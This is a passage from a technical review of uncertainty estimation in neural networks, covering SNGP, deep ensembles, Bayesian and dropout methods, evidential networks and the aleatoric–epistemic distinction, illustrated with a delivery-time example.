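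1. A clustering method called k-means chooses a set of centres to represent the training inputs, and training then adjusts their positions.
2. For a new input, the network finds δ, the distance to the nearest centre.
3. It turns δ into a weight between 0 and 1, ν = 1/(1 + exp(6.9 − δ/γ)). The weight is 0.001 at a centre, 0.5 at a distance of 6.9γ and 0.999 at 13.8γ.
4. The final variance is (1 − ν) times the learned variance plus ν times a preset value η.

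Suppose the restaurant's learned variance is 1 everywhere, the last centre is at 10 kilometres, γ is 1 kilometre and η is 20. The final variance is then 1.02 at 10 kilometres, 3.5 at 15 and 19.2 at 20. If the true relation is a straight line, the actual error variance at 20 kilometres is 3.14, so the formula's estimate is much too high. If riders tire as in the earlier example, the average squared error there is 21.6, and the estimate is nearly right. The restaurant cannot tell from its records which value of η to choose.

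Training sets γ from little evidence, because most training inputs lie close to a centre. Those inputs can show that the blend must not begin too soon, but not how quickly errors grow outside the data.

In the toy problem with the curve x·sin(x), Detlefsen and colleagues compared their full method with five others, including a Gaussian process and an ensemble. Theirs was the only one that followed the changing noise, avoided underestimating it and gave a high variance outside the training data. The distance formula helped less on real data sets, probably because most held-out examples lie near training inputs, where the formula has almost no effect.

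### Training where there are no outputs

Segonne, Zainchkovskyy and Hauberg (2022), in *Robust uncertainty estimates with out-of-distribution pseudo-inputs training*, argue that such formulas are hard to tune and lack a principled basis. They instead add terms to the loss where there are no data. They estimate the density of the training inputs, draw points from the estimated density and move each point in small steps towards lower density, so that it ends up beyond the edge of the data or in a gap. These synthetic inputs have no outputs from which to calculate prediction errors, so the added term instead penalises the network if its predicted distribution over possible variances differs from a preset one.

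The network can learn to predict the mean before the synthetic inputs are introduced, so these inputs need not affect that prediction. An earlier method, noise-contrastive priors, lacks this separation. In a comparison by Segonne and colleagues, the method improved the uncertainty estimates but smoothed the mean too much.

In a simple regression test without synthetic inputs, the predicted variance settled at an arbitrary constant outside the data. Adding synthetic inputs only near the edge of the data brought the variance to the preset level both there and farther out. This is useful because synthetic inputs cannot fill a space with thousands of dimensions.

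However, Segonne and colleagues set that level to the largest noise in the training data. This helps if the network would otherwise extrapolate a small variance, but the largest noise doesn't measure how wrong the mean may be. The courier's noise is the same at every distance, so this level would give roughly the noise-only interval and its 73% coverage at 20 kilometres.

*NOMU* (Heiss, Weissteiner and colleagues, 2022) trains a separate output, r(x), only for doubt, in problems with little or no noise. Besides the squared prediction error, the loss has two terms for r. One adds r² at every training input, which pulls r towards zero there. The other adds the average of exp(−c·r(x)) over the whole input range, approximated by sampling, which pushes r up everywhere. A penalty on the network's weights keeps r smooth, so it rises gradually with distance from the training inputs, including in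 the gaps between them. With trips only at 0 and 10 kilometres, this approach would raise doubt at 5 kilometres, where the straight-line formula gives its smallest variance. A preset maximum again limits the doubt.

Altering real examples is one way to replace a preset level with measured errors. *Principled Input-Output-Conditioned Post-Hoc Uncertainty Estimation for Regression Networks* (Bramlage and Curio, 2025) leaves a trained network unchanged and trains a second one to predict the variance of the first network's errors. The second network receives both the original input and the first network's prediction. In depth estimation, that prediction is a depth map, and the map for an unfamiliar scene may look unlike any map for a familiar one. Bramlage and Curio argue that the distance between the maps can therefore indicate uncertainty.

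They tested the idea on a network that had learned to estimate depth in photographs of rooms. A randomly chosen mirror-image room received a higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen ordinary room 79% of the time, compared with 97% for an ensemble. The method also did far worse than the ensemble on street scenes. It detected both mirror-image rooms and streets much better when the second network also trained on altered photographs, such as blurred ones. A blurred room has the same true depths as the original, so the second network could learn from real errors on unusual inputs. Its variance may still be too large or too small on a street scene, because blurring a room changes it very differently from replacing it with a street.

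### Distance inside a network

SNGP (spectral-normalised neural Gaussian process), first described in 2020, measures distance between the features a network computes in its hidden layers. *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* (Liu, Padhy and colleagues, 2022) supports it with a worst-case argument.

Suppose a classifier has no information about whether a delivery will arrive cold. If it gives "cold" a probability of 0.9, its negative log-likelihood is 0.11 if the food is cold and 2.3 if it is warm. A probability of 0.5 makes the loss 0.69 either way, and any other probability has a higher worst-case loss. Liu and colleagues prove that equal probabilities minimise the worst-case loss for any number of classes and for a broad family of losses. The classifier with the lowest worst-case loss therefore uses its learned probabilities for inputs from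 the training domain and equal probabilities for all others.

They describe this strategy as conservative. It assumes that, outside the training domain, the true class could always be the one that makes the prediction worst, and that the classes are all distinct in meaning. But a network trained on ordinary trucks could sensibly give "truck" a high probability for a pickup truck, even if it had never seen one. The proof shows only that a classifier needs to recognise inputs from outside its domain. A distance measure can identify these inputs if it captures relevant differences, such as how two sentences differ in meaning.

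Liu and colleagues define distance as the average distance to the training data, which can miss gaps between training points. If the restaurant has five trips at 0 kilometres and five at 10, the average distance is 5 kilometres everywhere from 0 to 10, so the middle of the gap counts as no farther away than the recorded trips. *Draining Fictitious Knots* (2026) uses the distance to the nearest training point, which is 5 kilometres in the middle and 0 at either end. It also proposes a test that samples directions away from the nearest point and counts how often uncertainty rises. Whichever definition is used, the Gaussian process in SNGP does become more uncertain in such a gap, because its kernel gives nearby examples much more influence than distant ones.

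An ordinary classifier's confidence depends on how far the features lie from the boundary between classes, not on how far they lie from the training data. One of SNGP's two changes to an ordinary network is to replace the last layer with an approximate Gaussian process, whose variance rises as the features move away from those of the training examples. SNGP approximates the process's kernel with random cosine functions, which turns the last layer into a linear model with uncertain weights. One pass through the network then gives both the prediction and its variance.

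The other change concerns the hidden layers, which may give very different inputs nearly the same features, a problem called feature collapse. For example, a hidden layer might copy the delivery distance up to 10 kilometres and output 10 for every longer trip. It would lose no information about the training trips, but a 20-kilometre trip would have the same features as a 10-kilometre one, so a Gaussian process in the last layer would give both the same low variance.

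To prevent this, SNGP uses spectral normalisation, which limits how much each layer can stretch differences between its inputs. Many modern networks consist of residual blocks, which output x + g(x), the block's input plus a learned change. Suppose two inputs are a distance d apart, and their learned changes differ by at most αd, with α below 1. By the triangle inequality, the outputs are then between (1 − α)d and (1 + α)d apart. After ten such blocks with α = 0.5, they are between about d/1,000 and 58d apart. Different inputs therefore cannot collapse to the same output, but the differences that should raise the uncertainty could still shrink about a thousandfold.

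In practice, Liu and colleagues relax the limit further, because a strict limit can leave a network unable to learn much. Many networks also reduce their inputs to fewer dimensions, so they can't preserve every distance. Even so, in a demonstration with two crescent-shaped classes, a network with both spectral normalisation and the Gaussian process gave low confidence away from the data, while a network with only one of them still gave high confidence there.

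A related approach estimates how common an input's features were in training. According to *probly* (2026), Deep Deterministic Uncertainty fits a normal distribution to the features of each class and treats low density as a sign of high epistemic uncertainty. It estimates noise from the entropy of the class probabilities, so an ambiguous but familiar image can have high noise and low epistemic uncertainty. However, a density doesn't translate directly into a probability of error, so this score can rank inputs by familiarity without showing how often the predictions will be wrong.

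Recent tests give some support to distance-aware networks. *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk* (2026) compared estimated doubt with a computed reference value for the expected extra error. The correlation was 0.65 for a version of SNGP and 0.38 for another method that puts a Gaussian process on learned features but doesn't use spectral normalisation. Spectral normalisation may help by preserving distance better, but it also restrains the network in other ways that could improve its predictions. *Is the Last Layer Sufficient for Uncertainty Quantification?* (2026) found that SNGP's variance rose with distance from three clusters of points. The same was true of two methods that estimate the uncertainty of an ordinary network's weights after training, so special training isn't always necessary, at least in two dimensions.

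For harder problems, *Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) cites direct comparisons in which distance-aware single networks matched or beat ensembles at detecting unfamiliar inputs. The review *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) warns that the reliability of these methods depends on the network's design and training, so a good result with one network doesn't guarantee a good result with another.

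### Applicability domains in chemistry

Chemists who predict the properties of compounds have long used a simpler form of the similarity argument. They define an applicability domain, the set of compounds for which they trust a model, and treat predictions for all other compounds as unreliable instead of giving them wider intervals.

*A General Approach for Determining Applicability Domain of Machine Learning Models* (2024) defines a model's applicability domain by the density of its training data. It places a small bump of probability, called a kernel, around each training example and adds them together. A new material belongs to the domain if the density at its position exceeds a cutoff. The method can set the cutoff by checking where predictions have large errors, where uncertainty estimates become unreliable, or where the chemistry differs from that of the training set. This bases an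 otherwise arbitrary cutoff on something chemists care about, but it requires held-out examples unfamiliar enough to reveal these changes.

An applicability domain can be based on predicted variance instead of similarity to the training data. *Data-driven approach to the design of complexing agents for trivalent transuranium elements* (2025) uses the variance from a mean-variance network to decide which compounds belong in the domain. Most of the largest errors fell outside it, so the variance identified many bad predictions. But the same kind of estimate hardly distinguished solid from liquid boron nitride, so a low variance doesn't show that a compound resembles the training set.

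### When distance is a poor guide

Raw distance works for the courier because a kilometre means the same thing throughout the records. Two photographs, however, can be far apart in pixel values for reasons that don't matter. Heiss and colleagues give the example of a network that recognises facial expressions. Changing the background colour alters many pixels but should hardly affect the prediction, whereas the network should be much less certain after a change to the mouth and eyes, even though few pixels differ. They therefore let the doubt output use features from the prediction network, which has learned what matters for the task.

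Distances are also less informative when inputs have many dimensions. Suppose each input consists of 3,072 independent standard normal numbers, as many as in a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels. The distance between two random inputs averages about 78, with a standard deviation of only about 1. A new input is then almost equally far from all the training examples, and a squared-exponential kernel with a length scale of 1 would give it almost no correlation with any of them. The effect is weaker in real images because neighbouring pixels are correlated, but *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) also names the limitations of distance measures on images as a weakness of feature-density methods.

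Learned features reduce these problems but bring back the risk of feature collapse. A network trained to recognise expressions generalises better if its features leave out the background. However, those features could also leave out signs that a picture comes from a type of camera absent from the training data. The network should ignore a difference only if it doesn't affect the answer, and the training data may contain no evidence of whether it does.

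The form of the relation can also matter more than distance. If the height of the tide at a harbour repeats with a known period, a measurement today is good evidence about the height a hundred periods later. In the one-example calculation, replacing the squared-exponential kernel with a periodic one gives a total standard deviation of 0.437 at every whole number of periods from the example. This low uncertainty is correct if the period is constant.

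### The choice of prior

Bayesian methods average over all the functions that the data leave plausible. In *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks*, D'Angelo and Henning (2021) use periodic data to argue, more generally, that whether these functions disagree on unfamiliar inputs depends on the prior, which specifies how plausible each function was before the data arrived. Many researchers had assumed that the functions would naturally disagree on such inputs.

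Their simplest example has only two possible functions, which differ at every input. Once the data rule out one, the other is certain, even at inputs far from every training example. The Bayesian inference is correct, but its uncertainty is useless for recognising unfamiliar inputs.

With a squared-exponential kernel, the prior variance is the same everywhere, and each training example reduces the variance nearby. D'Angelo and Henning show that the remaining variance is roughly a constant minus an estimate of the density of the training inputs. This relation does not hold for the priors that common neural networks produce. A very wide network with random weights behaves like a Gaussian process, which makes exact inference possible. For ReLU networks, the corresponding kernel has a prior variance that changes with the input, and it doesn't measure the distance between inputs. Uncertainty therefore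 did not follow the training data even with exact inference, and networks of ordinary width behaved similarly.

Such a prior can be very strong. For example, if a ReLU network has no bias terms (the constants that networks usually add to each weighted sum), multiplying its input by ten also multiplies its output by ten. A single noise-free delivery at 2 kilometres would therefore determine its prediction at 20 kilometres exactly, whatever the prior over its weights.

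D'Angelo and Henning also tested a very wide ReLU network that had learned to tell pairs of handwritten digits apart. The most uncertain test digit had much higher uncertainty than the least uncertain picture of clothing. Comparing these extremes shows that the uncertainties overlap, but not how often a picture of clothing would get lower uncertainty than a digit.

On the periodic data, a Gaussian process with a squared-exponential kernel, whose uncertainty grew with distance from the training data, predicted worse than one with a periodic kernel, whose uncertainty stayed low far away. The average squared error on held-out data was 0.029 for the squared-exponential kernel and 0.014 for the periodic kernel, although both figures varied considerably between runs. Knowledge that lets a model predict well far from the training data also lowers its uncertainty there, so a prior chosen for its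 accuracy may detect unfamiliar inputs poorly.

This objection refutes the claim that Bayesian inference by itself makes uncertainty grow with distance. A modeler can still choose a prior that does so, as a precaution. Liu and colleagues' worst-case argument supports that choice when nothing reliable connects the training domain to the inputs outside it. However, such a prior also widens the intervals around distant predictions that would have been accurate. Whether to use it depends on how likely the pattern in the training data is to continue and how much harm a confident mistake would do.

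A prior can also combine a trusted pattern with possible departures from it by adding two kernels, so that each function is the sum of one function from each kernel. The restaurant could assume a straight line plus a smooth departure from it, with a standard deviation of 10 minutes and a length scale of 2 kilometres. The recorded trips provide almost no information about the departure from the line at 20 kilometres, so it adds a variance of 4 to the straight line's 3.14. The 95% interval would then extend at least 26 minutes either way, compared with 17 for the line alone. This is wider than necessary if the true relation is straight, but wide enough to include the average miss of more than twenty minutes if riders tire as before. The restaurant has to choose the 10 minutes from what it knows about riders and roads, because nobody has yet made a 20-kilometre trip.

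## Estimating the missing part from disagreement between models

Instead of choosing a preset variance, the restaurant could train several networks on its records and measure how much their predictions for a 20-kilometre trip differ. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, developed this idea into a method that many later researchers adopted. A deep ensemble works in four steps:

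1. Build several mean-variance networks of the same design, usually five, and give each one different random starting weights.
2. Train each network separately on all the data by minimising the negative log-likelihood, with the examples in a different random order.
3. For a new input, collect the predicted mean and noise variance from every network.
4. Use the average of the means as the prediction. Add the variance of the means to the average noise variance to get the total predictive variance.

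The last step is the law of total variance, with the five networks as a sample of the plausible models. Suppose all five predict a noise variance of 0.25 at two inputs, one near the training data and one far away:

| | Near the data | Far from the data |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted means | 2.0, 2.1, 1.9, 2.0, 2.0 | 5, 9, 2, 7, 12 |
| Average of the means | 2.0 | 7.0 |
| Average noise variance | 0.25 | 0.25 |
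| Variance of the means | 0.004 | 11.6 |
| Total predictive variance | 0.254 | 11.85 |
| Total standard deviation | 0.50 | 3.4 |

The noise-only standard deviation is 0.5 at both inputs. Disagreement between the models adds almost nothing to it near the data, but far from the data it raises the total to nearly seven times the noise-only value.

The means agree near the data because the loss pushes every network towards the same outputs there. Beyond the data, the means differ because they depend partly on each network's random starting weights. This disagreement is a sign that the data do not determine the answer there.

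Five networks give only a rough estimate of this spread. If their means were independent draws from a normal distribution of plausible predictions, and the truth was another draw, the variance of the five means would be too small on average, just as the fitted variance was for five trips at one distance. Correcting for this and allowing for the error in the ensemble's average would raise the variance from 11.6 to 17.4. Chance matters even more, because in 95% of such ensembles the standard deviation of the means would be between 0.3 and 1.5 times the true standard deviation.

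Lakshminarayanan and colleagues demonstrated the method on 20 noisy points from a cubic curve. A network that learned the noise variance gave better uncertainty estimates than the spread of five networks trained on squared error. Combining five mean-variance networks improved the estimates further, especially away from the data. They also trained networks on handwritten digits and tested them on letters. As they added networks, the predicted probabilities for letters became more evenly spread across the digit classes, as they should for images that belong to none of them.

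### One network with uncertain weights

A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights instead of a single set of weights. The added term is again the variance of the predicted means, here across draws from this distribution. The ideal distribution is the posterior, but computing it takes too much computation for most networks.

A common approximation gives every weight its own independent normal distribution. Training adjusts the means and variances to bring these distributions as close as possible to the posterior. Ancell, Bennett and colleagues (2022), in *An out-of-distribution discriminator based on Bayesian neural network epistemic uncertainty*, used this approach to estimate the brightness of an event in small synthetic images, with 100 draws of the weights per image. The noise estimate was highest when there was no event or only a faint one, because background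 noise then obscures the brightness. For images with no event, the spread between draws was low even though the noise estimate was high, as it should be, because such images made up half of the training data.

Monte Carlo dropout, which Kendall and Gal used for their 50 passes per photograph, is easier to add to an existing network. In *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, Gal and Ghahramani (2015) argued that training with dropout approximates Bayesian inference, so that each pass uses a network drawn from a distribution.

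The spread between passes can depend more on the dropout rate than on the data. Suppose the restaurant predicts delivery time as a single weight multiplied by distance, and dropout sets that weight to zero in a fifth of the passes. If the average prediction is 40 minutes, the passes give either 50 minutes or 0, with a standard deviation of 20. Copying every record a thousand times would leave the weight and the spread unchanged. The spread is smaller in a network with many units. However, *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks* (Foong, Burt and colleagues, 2019) cites an earlier finding that more data do not reduce the spread in linear models if the dropout rate and the penalty on the weights stay fixed.

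Another option is to treat only the last layer's weights as uncertain. Moberg, Svensson and colleagues (2019), in *Bayesian Linear Regression on Deep Representations*, first train a mean-variance network in the usual way. They then treat the outputs of its last hidden layer, z(x), as the inputs to a Bayesian linear regression. The total predictive variance is

σ²(x) + z(x)ᵀ V z(x), where V = (I/g + ZᵀΣ⁻¹Z)⁻¹.

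Z contains the hidden outputs for the training examples, Σ is a diagonal matrix of their predicted noise variances, and g is the prior variance of each weight. If the noise is constant and g is very large, the second term is the noise variance times the leverage, computed from the hidden outputs instead of the original inputs. Unlike the two sampling methods, this method takes only one pass through the network.

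On five of ten standard regression data sets, this single network had a better average negative log-likelihood than the published figure for a five-member ensemble. The two were equal on one data set, and the single network was worse on the other four. Many of the differences were within the margin of error, and the test examples came from the same data as the training examples.

The formula treats the hidden layers as exactly right. If feature collapse makes a long trip look like a short one, the added variance stays low. The added variance can also be large. Suppose one hidden unit outputs zero up to 15 kilometres and then rises by 1 for each further kilometre. The recorded trips contain no information about its weight in the last layer, so that weight keeps its prior variance g. At 20 kilometres the unit outputs 5, which adds 25g to the predictive variance, or 2.5 if g is 0.1 and 25 if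 g is 1. Moberg and colleagues chose g by testing it on held-out examples, but tests on trips shorter than 10 kilometres could not determine which value is right for this unit.

### Confident predictions in gaps

Suppose the restaurant has records of many trips of about 2 kilometres and many of about 8, but none in between. The curve a network fits can bend, and the records don't determine where in that gap it should. The network's uncertainty should therefore be larger in the gap than at either end.

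Foong and colleagues proved that Monte Carlo dropout cannot give this result in a network with one hidden layer of ReLUs, as long as dropout leaves the inputs alone. The prediction is a weighted sum of the hidden units' outputs, hᵢ(x), plus a constant b. Dropout makes the weights wᵢ vary independently, so their variances add:

variance of the prediction at x = Var(w₁)h₁(x)² + Var(w₂)h₂(x)² + … + Var(b).

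Each hᵢ is zero on one side of a threshold and rises in a straight line on the other. Its square is flat and then curves upwards, so it is convex, and a sum of convex functions is also convex. Between two points, a convex function never exceeds the larger of its values at those points. If the variance is 0.01 at both 2 and 8 kilometres, it is at most 0.01 everywhere in the gap.

For independent normal weights, Foong and colleagues proved a slightly looser limit. If the straight line between two inputs passes through the origin, the variance at any point on that line closer to the origin than both inputs is at most the sum of the variances at the two inputs. If the restaurant measured distances from the middle of the gap, this limit would allow a variance of 0.02 in the gap. A better training procedure cannot remove either limit.

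Several weights must change together, compensating for one another, to move the bend while still fitting the recorded trips. If the weights vary independently, a change large enough to move the bend usually spoils the fit at 2 or 8 kilometres. Training then reduces the variances to preserve the fit, and the uncertainty in the gap disappears. In *'In-Between' Uncertainty in Bayesian Neural Networks*, Foong, Li and colleagues (2019) confirmed that independence was the cause. They kept the first layer fixed and used a full Bayesian regression for the last layer, which allows its weights to vary together, and the uncertainty grew in the gap.

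The courier's straight-line formula also gives a low variance in the middle of a gap, which is correct if the relation is straight. Foong and colleagues therefore checked what exact inference would give for networks. They used two references, a slow sampling method that comes close to the exact posterior and a Gaussian process equivalent to an infinitely wide network. On a small data set with two clusters, both references gave nearly the same results, with much higher uncertainty between the clusters than at them. With independent weights or dropout, the uncertainty was about the same in both places. *Generalized Variational Inference in Function Spaces* (2022) reports the same contrast on this example.

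In the gap, the approximate standard deviations were often about a tenth of the reference values. If the reference is right, a nominal 95% interval built from them would contain the underlying curve only about 16% of the time.

The theorems don't hold for deeper networks. Foong and colleagues proved that with two hidden layers, either approximation can produce almost any pattern of means and variances. But in their experiments with up to four hidden layers, training didn't find the right pattern. Even when they started from weights that gave high uncertainty in the gap, further training removed it, so the training objective must be at least partly responsible. *Liberty or Depth* (2020) presents the problem as less serious. It found that deeper networks with independent weights do show some extra uncertainty in gaps, and that this increases with depth, though it remains smaller than with the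 slow sampling method.

The failure also appears in real data. In the paper on in-between uncertainty, Foong and colleagues sorted each data set by one input, trained models on the outer two thirds and tested them on the middle third. They repeated this for every input and compared the results with random splits. The table gives average test log-likelihoods (higher is better) for two of the data sets.

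| Method (one hidden layer) | Naval, random | Naval, gap | Energy, random | Energy, gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 5.75 | −886 | −1.02 | −68 |
| Independent normal weights | 6.04 | −1,962 | −0.75 | −42 |
| Linearised Laplace | 6.40 | −16 | −0.82 | −6 |

On the naval ship-propulsion data, a score of −1,962 means that a typical error in the gap was about 63 times the stated standard deviation. This problem did not show up with random splits. The linearised Laplace method uses the same kind of formula as the Bayesian last layer, but covers the weights in all layers and allows them to vary together. Its intervals were still too narrow in the gap, but by far less. Its computing time grows with the cube of the number of weights. On several other data sets, including wine quality and protein structure, all the methods did about equally well in the gap, presumably because the relation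 between inputs and outputs was similar there and on either side.

Poor uncertainty estimates in gaps can also lead to poor choices of new data. Foong and colleagues started with five examples from the naval data and repeatedly added the one with the highest predicted variance, until they had added 50. With the Gaussian process, the final error was 0.04, compared with 0.12 when examples were picked at random. With a network that had one hidden layer and independent weights, the error was 0.94, compared with 0.15 for random picks. The examples selected using this network included too many from the outer edges and none from the clusters nearest the middle.

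### Evidential networks

An ordinary classifier predicts a 70% chance of cold food whether 7 out of 10 past deliveries were cold or 7,000 out of 10,000. An evidential network is designed to distinguish these cases with one network and one pass. For each class k, it outputs a number eₖ, called evidence, which works like a count of examples. In the original design, αₖ = eₖ + 1, and S is the sum of the αₖ over all K classes. The probability of class k is αₖ/S, and the uncertainty is K/S.

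With evidence of 7 for cold and 3 for warm, the αₖ values are 8 and 4, so the probability of cold food is 0.67 and the uncertainty is 0.17. With evidence of 7,000 and 3,000, the probability is 0.70 and the uncertainty is 0.0002. With no evidence, the probability is 0.5 and the uncertainty is 1. The αₖ values define a Dirichlet distribution, which describes how plausible each possible set of class probabilities is and narrows as S grows.

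It is difficult to train the network to output the right counts. Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022), in *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation*, point out that the training data contain outcomes, such as cold or warm, but no examples of the correct amount of uncertainty. Several methods therefore average a loss for ordinary probabilities over the predicted Dirichlet distribution. Bengs and colleagues show that minimising this average does not make the network's output represent its uncertainty faithfully.

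The squared loss shows why. Let y be 1 for a cold delivery and 0 for a warm one, and let p be the unknown chance of cold food. If the predicted distribution of p has mean m and variance v, then

average of (y − p)² = (y − m)² + v.

The first part depends only on the average probability, so v only penalizes uncertainty. For the ten recorded deliveries, α values of 8 and 4 give an average loss of 0.228. Multiplying both by ten leaves the probability at 0.67 but reduces the loss to 0.213. The loss keeps falling as the evidence grows, and approaches its minimum of 0.21 as the network's distribution over p narrows to 0.7. The same is true after 10,000 deliveries, so this result doesn't depend on sample size. Bengs and colleagues extend the argument to all convex losses, including the negative log-likelihood, using Jensen's inequality, which states that the loss at an average prediction is never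 more than the average loss.

Defenders of evidential networks reply that practical versions also penalise departures from a prior. Bengs and colleagues themselves explain that a suitable penalty produces a correct Bayesian posterior for a single unknown probability. *Generalized Evidential Deep Learning* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) builds on this connection with a loss that adds 1/τ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the predicted Dirichlet distribution and the prior, where τ sets how strongly each example counts.

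This prevents infinite certainty, but the total evidence still doesn't reflect the amount of data. The restaurant's ten deliveries and a record of 10,000 with the same proportions have the same average loss, so they have the same best prediction. With τ = 10 and the original prior, the best evidence is 7 for cold and 3 for warm in both cases, because τ determines the total. A Bayesian posterior would have 7,000 and 3,000 after the longer record. At 20 kilometres, where there are no examples, the loss again has no terms, so the evidence depends on how the network extrapolates.

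Liu and colleagues accept part of the criticism, acknowledging that their method uses a single setting of the weights and does not represent uncertainty about them. They also note that evidential uncertainty does not shrink to zero with unlimited data. They interpret it instead as "distributional uncertainty" about the class probabilities, and report that their method detects unfamiliar inputs about as well as existing evidential methods.

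Other papers defend evidential networks, mostly on practical grounds. *An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model* (2026) applies the approach to clicks on search results. It accepts that the loss favours complete certainty, and to prevent this it adds a term that rewards spread-out predictions and stops training early. It regards the result as a useful proxy for uncertainty. *Variational Inference for Evidential Deep Learning* (2026) argues that statistical theory supports the standard design. *Generalized Regularized Evidential Deep Learning Models* (2025) stresses how little computation a single pass takes, but acknowledges reports that evidential uncertainty can mislead.

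These replies give reasons to try evidential uncertainty for ranking inputs, where only the order matters. They don't answer Bengs and colleagues' objection to the size of the uncertainty, because the network's designer still sets that size through the choice of penalty, prior or stopping time.

### When all the members are wrong

Disagreement between the members of an ensemble doesn't measure the mistakes they share. Suppose the restaurant uses an ensemble of five straight lines, each fitted by least squares to the same eleven trips. Only one line has the smallest sum of squared errors, and training reaches it from any starting point, so all five lines are identical and their disagreement at 20 kilometres is zero. The correct variance from uncertainty about the line is 2.14 there, and if riders tire as before, the line's prediction is also off by 4.3 units, or more than twenty minutes.

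Fitting each line to a random resample of the trips would restore most of the missing 2.14. But all the lines would be straight, so on average they would still be off by the same 4.3 units. Including models of a different form can reveal this kind of error. A line and a curve with a squared term, both fitted to these eleven trips, would typically differ by about 3 minutes at 10 kilometres and by more than 40 minutes at 20.

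Neural networks trained from different random starts rarely reach identical weights, so they usually disagree to some extent. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues therefore train every network on the full data. Resampling made their results worse, because a typical resample contains only 63% of the distinct examples. But networks of the same design, trained on the same data, also learn similar features. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues trained networks on images of digits and tested them on images of letters. The networks agreed most on "I", which looks like a 1. Adding more networks would not help with an image like this, because they would learn what a 1 looks like from the same training data.

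The problem may grow as networks get larger. Kaur (2025), in *Entropy-Regularized Gradient Estimators for Approximate Bayesian Inference*, cites findings that ensemble members become more alike as they get larger and more accurate. Rewarding them for predicting differently can reduce their accuracy. According to other work Kaur cites, one good large network can be better than an ensemble for unfamiliar inputs, though diversity remains important when data are limited.

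Kaur compared ordinary deep ensembles with several methods that train the members together and push them apart. Each method used ten networks to classify small photographs into ten kinds of object, with photographs of house numbers as unfamiliar inputs. Ordinary ensembles reached 85.9% accuracy, and their disagreement was 1.88 times as high on house numbers as on ordinary test images. Stein variational gradient descent, one of the methods that push members apart, reached 85.4% accuracy and a ratio of 1.95. Both differences were smaller than the variation between runs. A version with stronger repulsion reached 83.8% accuracy, also within that variation. Pushing the members apart had no clear benefit, and it adds computation because each training update has to compare all 45 pairs of networks.

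### What the extra models cost

An ensemble of ten takes about ten times as much computing as a single network of the same size, both to train and to make each prediction. It also needs ten times as much memory to store. The networks can train and run at the same time on separate machines, which reduces the delay but not the total work. The other methods divide the cost differently:

| Method | Training | Passes for one prediction |
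|---|---|---|
| Mean-variance network, noise only | one network | 1 |
| Deep ensemble | usually five networks | 5 |
| Independent normal weights | one network, with a mean and a variance for each weight | 100 in Ancell and colleagues' tests |
| Monte Carlo dropout | one network | 50 in Kendall and Gal's tests |
| Bayesian last layer | one network, plus a linear regression | 1 |
| Evidential network | one network | 1 |

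Most of the improvement in accuracy comes from the first few networks in an ensemble. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, Lakshminarayanan and colleagues measured an error rate of 22.2% for one network, 19.1% for five and 18.7% for ten. Going from five networks to ten doubled the computation but reduced the error by only 0.4 percentage points.

Accuracy on familiar photographs doesn't measure the value of disagreement on unfamiliar inputs. In Willow and colleagues' 2025 tests, ten networks predicted the energy of solid boron nitride hardly better than one did, but only the ten networks' uncertainty separated the solid from the familiar liquid. That difference could easily justify ten times the computing for a chemist who can run a slow quantum-mechanical calculation whenever the uncertainty is high.

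## Whether noise and lack of data can be separated

Many users of ensembles treat the average noise variance as a measure of chance and the disagreement between members as a measure of ignorance. This assumes that the two are distinct and that each number measures the right one. Several recent papers dispute one or both assumptions.

### Several meanings for two words

*Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy* (Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci, 2025) shows that respectable definitions of epistemic uncertainty contradict each other, using an example like this one. Suppose the restaurant knows that the chance of food arriving cold on some route is either 0 or 1, but not which. If epistemic uncertainty is measured by how much the plausible models disagree, as is common, it is at its maximum. If it is measured by how many models are still plausible, it is almost zero, because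 only two remain out of infinitely many. A third definition uses the density of nearby training data, which the example doesn't specify.

What counts as noise can also change. If the restaurant starts recording the wind, it can predict some of the variation it used to treat as noise. *JUCAL* (2026) makes this point about measuring additional features, and *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) says noise is irreducible only within a chosen modelling framework. Kirchhof and colleagues describe a stronger view, held by the engineers Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen, that the two labels only communicate which uncertainties a modeller intends to reduce.

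Even with fixed definitions, the uncertainty from noise and the uncertainty from lack of data are linked. In the courier's formula, the variance due to the uncertain line is the noise variance times the leverage. At 20 kilometres it is 2.14, and it would be 8.6 if the noise had twice the standard deviation. The interval widths for the two sources also don't sum to the total width. At that distance, the half-width is 1.96 for noise alone, 2.87 for the uncertain line alone and 3.47 for both together.

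Bickford Smith, Kossen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, argue that researchers use these two terms for more than two quantities. "Aleatoric" can refer to the spread of the training outputs, the spread of the test outputs, the uncertainty a model would still have after unlimited data, or the average uncertainty of the currently plausible models. "Epistemic" can refer to the reduction in uncertainty that unlimited data would bring, uncertainty about a model's weights, or the disagreement between plausible models. These quantities can coincide in special cases but generally differ.

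Uncertainty about weights is the easiest kind to tell apart from the rest. Suppose a model predicts delivery time as a × b × distance, and the data establish that a × b is 4. The prediction is then certain, but a and b could be 1 and 4, or 2 and 2. In *On the Epistemic Uncertainty of Overparametrized Neural Networks*, Rügamer (2026) proves that the same thing happens in ReLU networks with more units than they need, where unlimited data can determine the function but still leave the weights uncertain.

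The disagreement term can also differ from the amount by which more data would reduce entropy. If every rate of cold deliveries was equally plausible at first, then after one cold delivery and no warm ones, the predicted probability of cold food is 2/3, which has an entropy of 0.64. The average entropy of the plausible models is 0.50. The disagreement term is the difference, 0.14, which the standard calculation counts as epistemic uncertainty. But if the true rate is 0.5, unlimited data would raise the entropy to 0.69. Bickford Smith and colleagues therefore treat the disagreement term as an estimate of the long-run reduction in entropy, and often a poor one when data are scarce.

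### Uncertainty defined by a decision

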